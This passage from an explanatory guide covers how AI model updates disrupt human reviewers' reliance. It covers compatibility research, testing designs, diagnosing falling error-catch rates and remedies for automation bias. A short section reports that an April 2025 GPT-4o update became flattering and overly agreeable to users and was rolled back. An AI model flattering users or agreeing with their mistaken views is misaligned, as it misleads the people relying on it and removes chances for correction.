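| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 → 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 → 0.77 | 66% |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 → 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.77 | 40% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 → 0.84 | 76% |

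In the worst case, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for mature systems, because few suppliers replace a model trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000. Compatibility also depends on the cutoff that turns a risk score into a yes or no, which AUROC does not reflect.

#### Training that penalises new errors

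A developer normally trains a model to minimise its loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. The usual loss takes no account of what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues add a term for this, which they call dissonance:

new loss = usual loss + λ × usual loss on the cases the old version got right

If λ is 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts double. A higher λ makes the update more compatible and leaves less room for other improvements. In all three tasks, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

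Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities, either on all examples or only on those the old model got right. Both methods did worse than penalising new errors, because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

### Later evidence

#### Tests with people

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied how an updated AI can give the same recommendation for a different reason. They asked crowd workers to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with advice and explanations from an AI. Partway through, the AI's explanations changed by different amounts for different groups, while its recommendations were the same for everyone.

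Wang and Yin found that people noticed the new explanations, but found no reliable evidence that the explanations changed how often people followed the AI's advice. On the loan task, where people had some knowledge of their own, their trust and satisfaction changed depending on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed. An update can therefore make users trust an AI more without improving its recommendations.

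The experiment can't show whether people adapt to new errors, because the recommendations did not differ between groups. Wang and Yin also cite work by Smith-Renner and colleagues suggesting that novices may expect an AI to correct its own errors over time. If so, the word "updated" alone might lead some users to check its work less. Neither this experiment nor Bansal's followed professionals through an update at work, so the size of the effect in real jobs is unknown.

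#### Language models

There is much stronger evidence that updates change individual answers. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted successive versions of several language models to the same tasks. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong and a slightly larger share went from wrong to right. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed these changes. Compatibility, the share of Llama 1's correct answers that Llama 2 also got right, was about 86%.

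Echterhoff and colleagues then trained a small add-on for the new model, which pulls its output towards the old version's wherever the new one is wrong. In the Llama case, the add-on cut the flips to wrong answers by 40%, but it also raised accuracy to 79.53%, so part of that reduction came from having fewer errors. The add-on slightly increased the flips for an update that had already raised accuracy by eight points. In mathematics, where one old model had been right only 3% of the time, the add-on lowered the new model's accuracy by three points and prevented hardly any flips.

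Language models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model the same 2,000 questions ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but while 15.3% of the questions improved reliably, 12.7% declined reliably. The threshold was lenient, since a change of two right answers in ten counted as reliable, and chance often produces that much on a question the model gets right half the time. But the typical change on the questions that met it was nine answers in ten, which is far too large to be noise.

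The losses also varied by subject. With Qwen 3, more law questions got worse than better, while the other three subjects improved. With Llama 3.1, physics was the subject that got worse. An update that improved results overall could therefore have helped an engineering firm and hurt a law firm, or the reverse.

Cacioli compared his repeated runs for Llama with a single run in which the model always chose its most probable next word. The single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Testers should therefore run each case more than once, using the settings their users get.

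In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested ways to predict which answers will flip from right to wrong after an update, without knowing the right answers. They studied six updates of small open models, using measures such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved. No measure worked best everywhere. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence ranked flips well (AUROC 0.82 to 0.85) among questions the old model had got right, but poorly (0.59 to 0.63) when nobody knew which questions those were.

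Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Of the three examples they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or three problems at most. Most of their measures require access to the model's internal workings, which customers of closed models don't have. Comparing the two versions on cases with known answers is still the better method.

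### Updates that users do not choose or notice

The claims company at least knew that its supplier had a new version. A supplier can also change an AI's instructions, the tools it can use, its safety policy or what it remembers about each user without changing the product's name. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the "same" agent may therefore behave differently from one occasion to the next, sometimes without its users' knowledge. That paper is theoretical, but Cacioli cites a study by Chen and colleagues that measured such a change. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

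Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed an AI's behaviour. Suppose a doctor enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The later diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor can't find out why they differ. Hatherley says that teams eventually recover as users adjust their mental models, but this depends on users finding out when the AI was wrong.

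A company can detect silent updates by running a fixed set of cases every week and comparing the answers with saved ones. Suppose it runs 50 claims, and 2% of the answers normally differ by chance. Five or more differences in one week would occur by chance only about once in six years. The update in the earlier example changed a tenth of all answers, so this check would probably reveal it within two weeks. If the AI remembers its users, the tester should run the cases from ordinary staff accounts, because the AI could answer differently on a fresh account.

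#### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and users found that it had become flattering and too ready to agree with them. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. A few days later, the company said that its standard test results had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for excessive agreement, and it went ahead with the update.

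OpenAI had tried the update on real users first, but whether people like an AI is a poor measure of how well they work with it. An AI that agrees with a reviewer's mistaken first impression may please the reviewer while removing the chance of a correction. Its accuracy on stored claims could stay the same, because those claims don't include the reviewer's opinion. Testers should include some cases in which the user gives the AI a mistaken opinion before asking for its advice.

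The episode shows that a release process can miss an important change in behaviour, but without a measure of people's work, it doesn't show how much worse that work became. Such changes may also be hard to prevent during training. *FlipGuard* (2024) points out that it is difficult to judge a language model's quality while it is learning people's preferences, so developers have trouble controlling precisely what changes.

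#### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, though developers could still use it through its API. Retiring a model forces every team still using it to update, and a team that works only in the chatbot can't go back if the replacement causes trouble.

Two weeks' notice of an update is enough to compare the models' answers on stored cases, but hardly enough to test users with the new model, correct a problem and release the model gradually. An organisation that depends on a supplier's model should therefore negotiate a notice period at least as long as its own update test. It should also save the old model's answers to the stored cases before the model is shut down, because nobody can produce them afterwards.

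### How to test an update

#### Classify the change

The tester first asks what the update could change for the user. The supplier's label is little help in judging this. Llama 3.1 was nominally a minor update, but Cacioli found a reliable change on about a fifth of the questions.

| Change | Check first | Test with users? |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Answers on stored cases | Yes, unless very few answers flip |
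| New instructions, tools, data or memory | Answers on stored cases | Yes, unless very few answers flip |
| New safety policy | Answers, refusals and omissions | Yes, if people now have to decide more cases alone |
| New screen or explanations | Whether the answers are still the same | Yes |
| New servers for the same model | Answers and response times on a sample | No, if both match |

If several changes arrive together, the tester should ask the supplier to separate them where possible. Otherwise, if the catch rate falls after an update that includes both a new model and a new screen, either could be the cause.

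#### List the answers that flip

The tester runs both versions on the same stored cases and sorts the results into new errors, fixed errors, cases both versions get wrong and cases both get right. When there are more than two possible answers, the tester also needs to check whether cases both versions get wrong have the same wrong answer. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that users may have learned to cope with a particular wrong answer, but a different one can still mislead them.

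The stored cases should include recent ones, since a set from launch day won't contain the small-business claims that arrived later. The supplier must not train on the stored cases, or the new version will look better than it is. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides for defence testers, warns that teams will almost certainly get the split between training and test data wrong at first, and advises them to save data for later.

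If nobody knows the right answers, an expert can find every flip by judging only the cases where the two versions disagree. On a yes/no task, one of them must be right. In the earlier example, the expert would judge 100 claims instead of 1,000. The expert should not know which version gave which answer.

Next, the tester looks for what the new errors have in common. If 20 of the 30 concern water damage, reviewers can learn to check those claims. If people can't recognise a pattern in the errors, a warning won't help much, and the company has more reason to refuse the update or ask for a more compatible one.

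#### Test real users on the flips

A random sample of cases would contain few new errors, so testers should choose cases from the list of flips. Suppose each of the ten reviewers decides 20 claims, made up of three new errors, three familiar errors, four fixed errors and ten claims that both versions get right. Half the reviewers see the old version's recommendations and half see the new version's. The tester compares the two groups' accuracy on the same claims. Because errors are unusually common in this test, the difference between the groups is more informative than either group's catch rate.

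The five reviewers with the new version would make 15 decisions on new errors. That is enough to distinguish a catch rate of 10% from one of 60%, but not 50% from 60%. At 15 minutes a claim, the test takes 50 hours of staff time, about a seventh of the team's working week.

Most participants should have long experience with the old version. Newcomers have nothing to unlearn, so testing only newcomers would make an incompatible update look harmless. The tester should also check whether reviewers keep overruling the AI on the claims it now gets right.

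#### Tell users what changed

A useful update notice lists the kinds of case the AI now handles better and the kinds it now handles worse, with an example of each. This helps users decide when to check the AI's work more than a general description such as "improved accuracy" does. For example, users might read that the AI is now more dependable on theft claims but wrong on one water-damage claim in five, and see a claim it gets wrong.

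Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users can solve the whole problem. Retraining people after frequent updates would take too much of their time, an update can change too many things to learn, and often nobody can summarise the changes in terms people would understand. They suggest also showing the AI's confidence, but warn that this confidence is often badly calibrated. The company can find out whether a notice works by giving it to some reviewers before they take the test and to others afterwards.

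#### Release in stages

The new version can first run silently on live claims while reviewers keep using the old one. This reveals flips that didn't appear in the stored cases. Next, perhaps two of the ten reviewers use it, then five, then all of them. The company should choose the early users at random instead of asking for volunteers.

Each reviewer should stay on one version during the release, and the screen should show which one. A reviewer who covers for a colleague and gets the other version has the same difficulty as a doctor in Hatherley's hypothetical example, who moves between two hospitals where the same AI has received different updates.

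A small first stage will reveal only large problems. Two reviewers handle 200 claims a week and miss about eight errors with the old version. The smallest rise that matters to the company, five missed errors per 1,000 claims, would add only one missed error a week, but chance alone typically changes the weekly count by about three. Even the whole team's total can hide a problem. In the earlier example, the team misses 40 errors a week with the old version and 39 with the new, so a company that counted only the total would not notice that its reviewers were missing nine in ten of the new errors.

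#### Keep a way back

The company should keep the old version available, along with its instructions, settings and data formats, and rehearse switching back to it. It should decide beforehand which result would trigger the switch and who can order it. It also needs a list of the decisions made with the new version, because switching back doesn't correct those.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the AI is also an update, and it becomes riskier the longer the team has used the new version. Suppose the claims reviewers have used the new version for a year and have forgotten the 70 kinds of error it fixed. If the company then restores the old version, they catch 60% of its 30 familiar errors but perhaps only 10% of the other 70. Team accuracy would be 90.7%, compared with 94.2% when they used the same version a year earlier. A late rollback therefore needs its own notice and test.

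### When the company can skip the team test

Users don't need to be re-tested if the screen hasn't changed and the update gives them no new errors to catch. If none of the AI's correct answers became wrong in 600 representative cases, the true rate of new errors is probably below 0.5%. At 1,000 claims a week, that is fewer than five new errors a week, and even if reviewers caught none of them, the increase would be below the company's threshold for action. This reasoning fails where a single error could be disastrous, or where the 600 cases include very few of the rare cases that matter most.

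The company can also skip the test if its records confirm that people accept whatever the AI recommends.

An urgent security fix may have to go out before anyone can test it with users. In that case, the company can compare the old and new versions' answers the same day, warn users about any new errors it finds, and run the team test afterwards. A staged release with close monitoring may be enough by itself where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. For some approved systems, legal rules about changes can require tests that the company would otherwise skip.

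### Compatibility against accuracy

Suppose the supplier offers the claims company a choice between the new version described earlier and a more compatible one. The compatible version is right on 930 claims instead of 940, but makes only five new errors.

| | More accurate version | More compatible version |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 94% | 93% |
| New errors per 1,000 claims | 30 | 5 |
| Team accuracy at first | 94.2% | 95.1% |
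| Team accuracy after reviewers learn the new errors | 95.7% | 95.3% |

The compatible version gives about nine more correct decisions a week while reviewers are learning the accurate version's new errors, and about four fewer a week after that. If the learning takes ten weeks, the accurate version gives more correct decisions in total only if the company keeps it for more than about 33 weeks, which is impossible if the supplier replaces its model every two months. Frequent updates therefore make compatibility more valuable. High staff turnover makes it less valuable, because new reviewers don't know the old errors.

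Compatibility matters only where users rely on the AI. If all 30 new errors fell among claims that reviewers always check carefully, they would do little harm. Bansal and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing updates that are compatible with a particular user's mental model from updates that are compatible for every user. Compatibility for every user is stricter but easier to measure, since it requires no information about users. However, it can lead a developer to give up accuracy to protect answers that nobody accepts without checking.

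Under Bansal and colleagues' definition, a new version can be compatible with the old one without keeping its faults. The score counts only cases the old version got right, so the new version could correct all 100 of the old version's errors and still score 100%.

The objection is stronger against the methods for achieving compatibility. A model that imitates its predecessor can learn its predecessor's mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues deliberately favour repeating an old mistake over making a different one. They warn that their method could carry over the old model's biases, but they did not test whether it does. Even the penalty on new errors favours the cases that the old version handled well. Suppose the old version was right on 95% of household claims and 75% of small-business claims. With λ at 1, the average household claim has a weight of 1.95 in training and the average small-business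 claim 1.75, so the customers whom the old version served worse get less weight.

The company can check for this by comparing both versions' accuracy for each customer group. If the old version wrongly refused claims from one group, correcting that fault should take priority over keeping the AI predictable for reviewers. To deal with the disruption, the company can warn reviewers about the new errors and have a second person check the affected claims until the catch rate recovers.

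## Finding the cause and choosing a response

Suppose the claims team's chart raises an alarm. The AI is still right 90% of the time, but the reviewers' catch rate seems to have fallen from 60% to 40%, and team accuracy from 94.2% to 93.1%. The company doesn't yet know whether these drops are real or what caused them, so it can't tell whether retraining the reviewers would help.

### Ruling out a measurement fault

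The measurement may have changed while the team stayed the same. The tester should check whether more records than usual fail to match, whether the seeded cases have become harder, and whether a new expert has taken over the re-reviews. In the earlier example, an expert who wrongly rejected 3% of correct recommendations reported about 26 false errors a week. If such an expert replaced one who made no mistakes, the catch rate would appear to fall from 60% to 48% (60 of 126). The tester can check for this by having the new expert re-judge 200 accepted claims that the old expert had found correct. About six rejections would suggest that the change of expert, not the reviewers, caused the drop.

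Another check is to look at related measures that should also have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies this check to the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell after AI was introduced. The average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The argument isn't conclusive, because a small study can miss a real fall in the second measure. For the claims team, a fall in the catch rate on both seeded and real errors would be harder to dismiss than a fall in only one.

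If the fall remains after these checks, the tester needs to know when it began. A cumulative sum chart designed for this change takes about eight weeks to raise an alarm, so the cause probably occurred weeks before the alarm. The last week in which the chart's total was zero gives a rough estimate of the starting date, which the tester can compare with the dates of updates, staff changes and new kinds of claim.

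### Splitting the change

The team-accuracy formula shows how much each rate contributed to the fall. The AI's accuracy did not change, so only two terms matter:

higher acceptance: 0.90 × (0.99 − 0.98) = +0.9 points

fewer catches: 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −2.0 points

Together, the two changes account for the fall of 1.1 points. The gain from higher acceptance offsets almost half of the loss, and both changes may come from the same habit of approving claims without much thought.

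If the AI's accuracy has changed as well, the split needs a third term. With Δ for the change in a rate and a bar for the average of its old and new values, the exact formula is:

change in team accuracy = Δ*a*·(*r̄* − *s̄*) + *ā*·Δ*r* + (1 − *ā*)·Δ*s*

The update described earlier raised the AI's accuracy from 90% to 94% but left team accuracy at 94.2%. According to the formula, the better AI added 2.0 points to team accuracy, but the fall in the catch rate from 60% to 35% subtracted 2.0 points.

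These contributions are only as precise as the rates used to calculate them. If the expert checked 100 AI errors in each period, the 2.0-point loss has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way.

The fall in the catch rate can be split further. Suppose reviewers opened every file at launch but now open only 78%, and they catch no errors in the files they skip. To catch 40% of errors overall, they must catch about 51% of those in the files they open. About 12 points of the 20-point fall then come from skipped files and eight from errors missed in opened ones. Giving reviewers more time might fix the skipping, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who reads the file and still can't see what is wrong.

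### Designs that separate causes

A split shows which rate moved, but finding out why usually requires a comparison in which one possible cause changes and the others stay the same.

#### Replaying old cases

The tester can run claims from launch through today's AI. If the AI gets as many of them right as it did at launch but does worse on current claims, the claims have probably changed and the AI hasn't. The tester can also slip old claims, with the AI's original recommendations, into the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers still catch 60% of the old errors but only 40% of current ones, current errors are harder to spot. If they catch only 40% of the old errors too, something about the reviewers or their working conditions has changed.

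Replaying old claims in the normal workflow can't distinguish lost skill from hurry, because both make reviewers miss errors in those claims. Giving reviewers unlimited time on a random half of the replayed claims would help tell the two apart. Reviewers should get claims that a colleague originally decided, since they may remember their own, and the tester should drop claims whose right answer has changed with the policy terms.

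Switching off the AI tests unaided skill more directly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with a randomly assigned AI assistant. The assistant was then removed without warning for three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and were less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout. The control group rules out the difficulty of the last problems as an explanation. But a person who gives up early may still know how to solve the problem, so a tester should record abandoned cases separately from wrong answers.

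#### Crossing AI versions with users

If the fall followed an update, the tester can try the old and new versions with both experienced and new reviewers. The catch rates in this table are invented.

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced reviewers | 60% | 35% | −25 points |
| New reviewers | 45% | 44% | −1 point |

Here the new version's errors are barely harder for newcomers, so the likely problem is the habits that experienced reviewers formed with the old version. A fall of 25 points in both groups would have meant that the new errors were harder for everyone. With 100 decisions on AI errors in each of the four cells, the 24-point difference between the two groups' changes has a margin of error of about 19 points. At 15 minutes each, those 400 decisions take 100 hours of staff time, and any claims the tester adds that the AI gets right take more.

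The tester can assign versions at random but not experience, so new reviewers may differ from experienced ones in age, training or ability, and people who disliked the AI may have left. Experience with the job is also different from experience with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital that replaced senior staff with juniors could therefore catch a smaller share of the AI's errors even if no one's habits had changed.

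#### Staggered rollout

A staged release also helps with diagnosis if the company chooses at random who gets the update first. Suppose the first group's catch rate falls from 58% to 42% after the update, while the waiting group's rate falls from 60% to 55%. The waiting group's five-point fall must have another cause, such as a busy month. Subtracting it from the first group's 16-point fall leaves 11 points attributable to the update.

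This method can't separate the effects of changes that arrive together, such as a new model and a new screen. It also underestimates the effect if the first group warns the others about what it has found, and once everyone has switched, there is no comparison group left.

### Interim measures while the cause is unknown

These tests can take weeks, and the team may miss 20 more errors a week while they run. The company can postpone further updates and new uses of the AI, which also avoids introducing more causes. It can also add a second check where errors are most likely. In the earlier example, 200 low-confidence claims contained 60 of the AI's 100 weekly errors. At the new catch rate, reviewers miss 36 of those 60. If second reviewers catch 40% of the 36, they prevent about 14 errors. At $5 a check and $200 an error, the company spends $1,000 a week to save almost $2,900. The second check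 saves money as long as second reviewers catch more than about 14% of the errors that reach them.

The company should keep recording the first reviewer's decision separately, or the errors caught by the extra check will make it look as if the first reviewers have improved. The first reviewers may also take less care because someone else will look at the claim.

Where mistakes can injure people, the interim measure may have to be stricter. Webb and Hunt suggest that when trust in a robot is too low for the task, the team can lower the robot's autonomy and temporarily give people more control. The task then depends less on trust, so the team can keep working before anyone has repaired the robot or restored people's confidence in it. Their suggestion is an argument, not an experimental result, and it assumes that people are ready to take over.

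### Matching the response to the cause

| What the diagnosis finds | Response to try first | Cost to the claims team (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers skip files because they lack time | Fewer claims or more staff | 55 hours a week to read 220 skipped files |
| Reviewers have time but defer to the AI | A first answer before the AI's advice | The same 55 hours |
| Reviewers judge claims worse without the AI | Practice without it | 10 hours a week, at one hour each |
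| Reviewers don't know where the AI fails | Training on those errors | 40 hours for one half-day session |
| Reviewers overrule correct advice | Reasons for the advice when trust is low | About an hour a week if 200 claims need a 15-second wait |
| An update caused new errors | A warning, then a rollback if it fails | Loss of the errors the update had fixed |
| The AI is weak on one kind of claim | No AI advice on those claims | 35 hours a week for 140 claims |

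The evidence for these responses is uneven. Most of the experiments were short, and several remedies failed or helped only some people.

#### Refresher training

There is only weak evidence that training, the usual response to human error, reduces over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that US Military Academy cadets were better calibrated in their views of AI than the general public and less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. The paper credits training, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, including having been selected by the academy.

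A trial with doctors is less encouraging. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, 44 physicians took 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors, then diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received advice without errors, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The newsletter says the training did not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial as single-blind and randomised, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Because every participant had taken the training, the trial cannot show whether it reduced the bias.

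The same course would take the claims team 200 hours, or $4,000 at $20 an hour. A half-day of training on the specific errors the reviewers miss would cost a fifth as much and address the problem more directly. The company would still have to test whether the shorter training works.

#### Exposing users to AI errors

Showing people the AI's mistakes may make them more suspicious of it without making them more careful. In the hotel-review experiment by He and colleagues described earlier, participants worked through eight reviews, corrected the AI's explanations and learned each time whether its advice had been right. Accuracy and relative AI reliance fell, as already described. Relative self-reliance went from 64% to 61%, so participants were no better at resisting bad advice. Among those who saw wrong advice first, relative AI reliance fell from 43% to 29%.

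The exercise may not have caused the falls, which were measured by comparing the same people before and after. He and colleagues found no significant difference in the changes between groups, including a control group that did the eight tasks as ordinary work. Fatigue may explain the falls, since sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. The experiment gives no reason to expect the exercise to help, but it doesn't prove that the exercise does harm.

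Two features of the exercise could explain why it didn't help. The AI was wrong in half of the eight examples but in only a fifth of the main tasks, so participants may have underestimated it. They also relied on the AI too little from the start, and teaching people about its errors is better suited to those who rely on it too much. A company that trains reviewers on examples where the AI is often wrong should tell them how often it is wrong in normal work, and should include examples of good advice that people tend to reject.

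#### Practice without the AI

People who only monitored a machine soon performed worse, so engineers proposed adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes over time. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes a version in which operators occasionally do small tasks by hand. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) similarly recommends that AI users alternate between assisted and unassisted work, but does not test this.

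Experiments on learning offer indirect support. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI improved high-school students' results in mathematics practice but left them worse at working alone than students who had no AI. An AI tutor that guided students largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though people who struggle may also ask more often. The paper suggests having people attempt a problem first, delaying help, or giving only partial hints.

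Unaided practice can be dangerous. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested driving assistance designed to keep learners improving, in two simulator studies with 60 learners in total. Unaided skill improved up to seven times as much with this assistance as with standard shared control, and there were 50% fewer collisions than with unaided practice. Where mistakes have serious consequences, assistance of this kind may be better than switching the AI off. Claims reviewers can practise safely on closed claims. Experienced reviewers may also need less practice, because they are keeping a skill, whereas the students and learner drivers were acquiring one.

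#### Making users commit to an answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance, such as requiring people to answer first or to pause. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, says that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. It also describes a study of 373 participants making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which none of three forcing methods reduced the bias from AI recommendations. This was particularly true of people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

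The wording of the question can also affect how often people miss errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts shown to people checking an AI's writing plan and draft. People asked about the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those asked a "what if" question missed them most often. The difference was statistically significant but small, and no other pair of groups differed reliably in over-reliance on the AI.

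Requiring reviewers to answer first makes sense when they have the time and skill to judge a claim but defer to the AI. At 1,400 claims a week, careful reading takes all of the team's 350 hours, so the rule would probably produce careless first answers.

#### Explanations and uncertainty

An explanation helps if it makes checking the AI's answer quicker than solving the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. If a claims AI quotes the clause that excludes a loss, the reviewer can check it in a minute. A fluent paragraph about why the claim looks valid may persuade the reviewer without making the claim easier to check. In a tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect. *From model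 failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this drop.

The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, with advice from a simulated AI. Each participant worked through 30 problems, learned the right answer after each, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' initial diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. The AI always displayed its confidence as a percentage, so showing uncertainty did not eliminate this overreliance.

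Srinivasan and Thomason then changed the AI's behaviour according to the last trust rating.

| Change | When | Effect at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the advice | Trust below 5 | Under-reliance down 13% to 31%, accuracy up 10% to 19% |
| Reasons the advice might be wrong | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance down 10% to 23%, accuracy up 8% to 20% |
| 10-second pause before deciding | Trust above 8 | Less over-reliance on science questions |
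| "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds | Trust below 5 | No clear benefit |

Showing the explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. When the AI was overconfident, constant counter-arguments left highly trusting people worse off than no intervention did.

These are some of the most useful results on timing, but each group had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people. Few employees would rate their trust after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately infer trust from how people used the system. A claims company could instead show counter-arguments on the types of claim where its reviewers miss the most errors, but that is a different intervention and would need its own test.

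#### Changing the function allocation

If people can't stay alert while the AI does most of the work, the company can give some of the work back to them. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people with less automation in a simulated air traffic control task were faster to resolve aircraft conflicts that the automation had missed. The drawback is that people have more manual work when the automation is functioning well.

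Another option is to send people only the cases that need them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives rules for releasing an AI's answer or passing it to an expert, so that the AI handles as much as possible while the error rate among released answers stays controlled. The rules require experts to evaluate a sample of the AI's work first. Without that step, the AI's own confidence can be a poor guide to which cases need a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* sent people the parts of a task where the AI's confidence was below 0.8. On one data set, the combination outperformed people alone and the AI alone. On two others, only 2.3% and 4.0% of the parts reached a person, because the AI was confident about nearly everything, and the method failed at detecting deception.

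The company can also withhold the AI's advice on the kinds of claims where the AI is weak. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of small-business claims, and reviewers accept 98% of its correct advice and catch 40% of its errors. The team is then right on 83.5% of these claims. If reviewers alone would be right on 82.5%, hiding the advice lowers accuracy by one percentage point, even though the AI alone is less accurate than the reviewers. Hiding it would raise accuracy only if reviewers caught fewer than 36% of the AI's errors.

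#### Limiting use, rolling back or suspending

Stronger responses also require comparing the current team with what would replace the AI. At launch, the claims reviewers were right 82.5% of the time before they saw the AI's advice. If the company suspended the AI because team accuracy had fallen to 93.1%, wrong decisions would rise from 69 to about 175 per 1,000 claims, or more if the reviewers' unaided skill had declined since launch. Suspension is the right choice if the team does worse than people alone, or if the AI can cause a disaster that people alone would not.

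A narrower limit often prevents most of the harm. If the problem is confined to small-business claims, the company can return to household claims only. Rolling back to the previous version makes sense when the evidence suggests that the new version caused the problem and the team has not yet adapted to it, but it won't restore reviewers' attention or bring back staff who have left.

### When the change is an improvement

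The company should investigate a rise in the catch rate as it would a fall, because errors may just have become easier to spot. If people have found a better way of working, the company has to decide whether to test it, write it into the concept of operations, teach it to others or restrict it. The decision depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake could do. For example, the company should stop reviewers from pasting the AI's reasons into customers' letters until it has tested whether those reasons are true.

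Suppose an observer notices in March that two of the ten reviewers ask the AI for evidence in the file against its recommendation. The concept of operations doesn't include this use. The two reviewers caught 15 of their last 20 checked errors, but reviewers with an ordinary 60% catch rate would do at least that well about one time in eight. The two may also have been the best reviewers already. The manager lets them continue, forbids them to copy the answers into letters and orders a test.

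In April, each of the ten reviewers decides 40 stored claims, half of which the AI gets wrong. They ask the question on a random half of the claims the AI gets wrong and a random half of those it gets right.

| Invented results | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, reviewer catches it | 58 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| AI right, reviewer accepts it | 98 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
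| Average time per claim | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |

The increase in errors caught is probably real, with a plausible range of 3 to 29 percentage points. The two-point fall in acceptance of correct recommendations could be chance. If the fall is real, asking the question on every claim would catch 16 more errors a week but overrule 18 more correct recommendations, making the team slightly less accurate. Asking it only on the 200 low-confidence claims, which contain 60 errors, would catch about ten more errors and overrule only about three more correct recommendations. The manager therefore limits the next test to those claims.

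From May to August, five randomly chosen reviewers ask the question on low-confidence claims and the other five don't. An expert checks 25 such claims from each group every week. After 16 weeks, the first group has caught 87 of 120 errors and the second 70 of 120. The first group has accepted 272 of 280 correct recommendations and the second 274 of 280. The practice now appears to catch about eight more errors a week, worth roughly $1,700, for $200 of reviewers' time. Even if the expert costs $40 an hour, the savings pay for both tests in about seven weeks.

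In September, the manager approves the question for low-confidence claims only, writes it into the concept of operations and trains the other five reviewers. The manager also keeps the ban on copying answers into letters and requires a new test when the AI is updated, because a new version may be worse at arguing against itself. The company then takes a new baseline.

### Checking that a remedy worked and lasted

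A remedy can seem to work because the company applied it after an unusually bad result. If the measured catch rate dips from 60% to 40% by chance and the manager then holds a training session, the next month's rate will probably be near 60% again. The session will appear to have raised it by 20 points.

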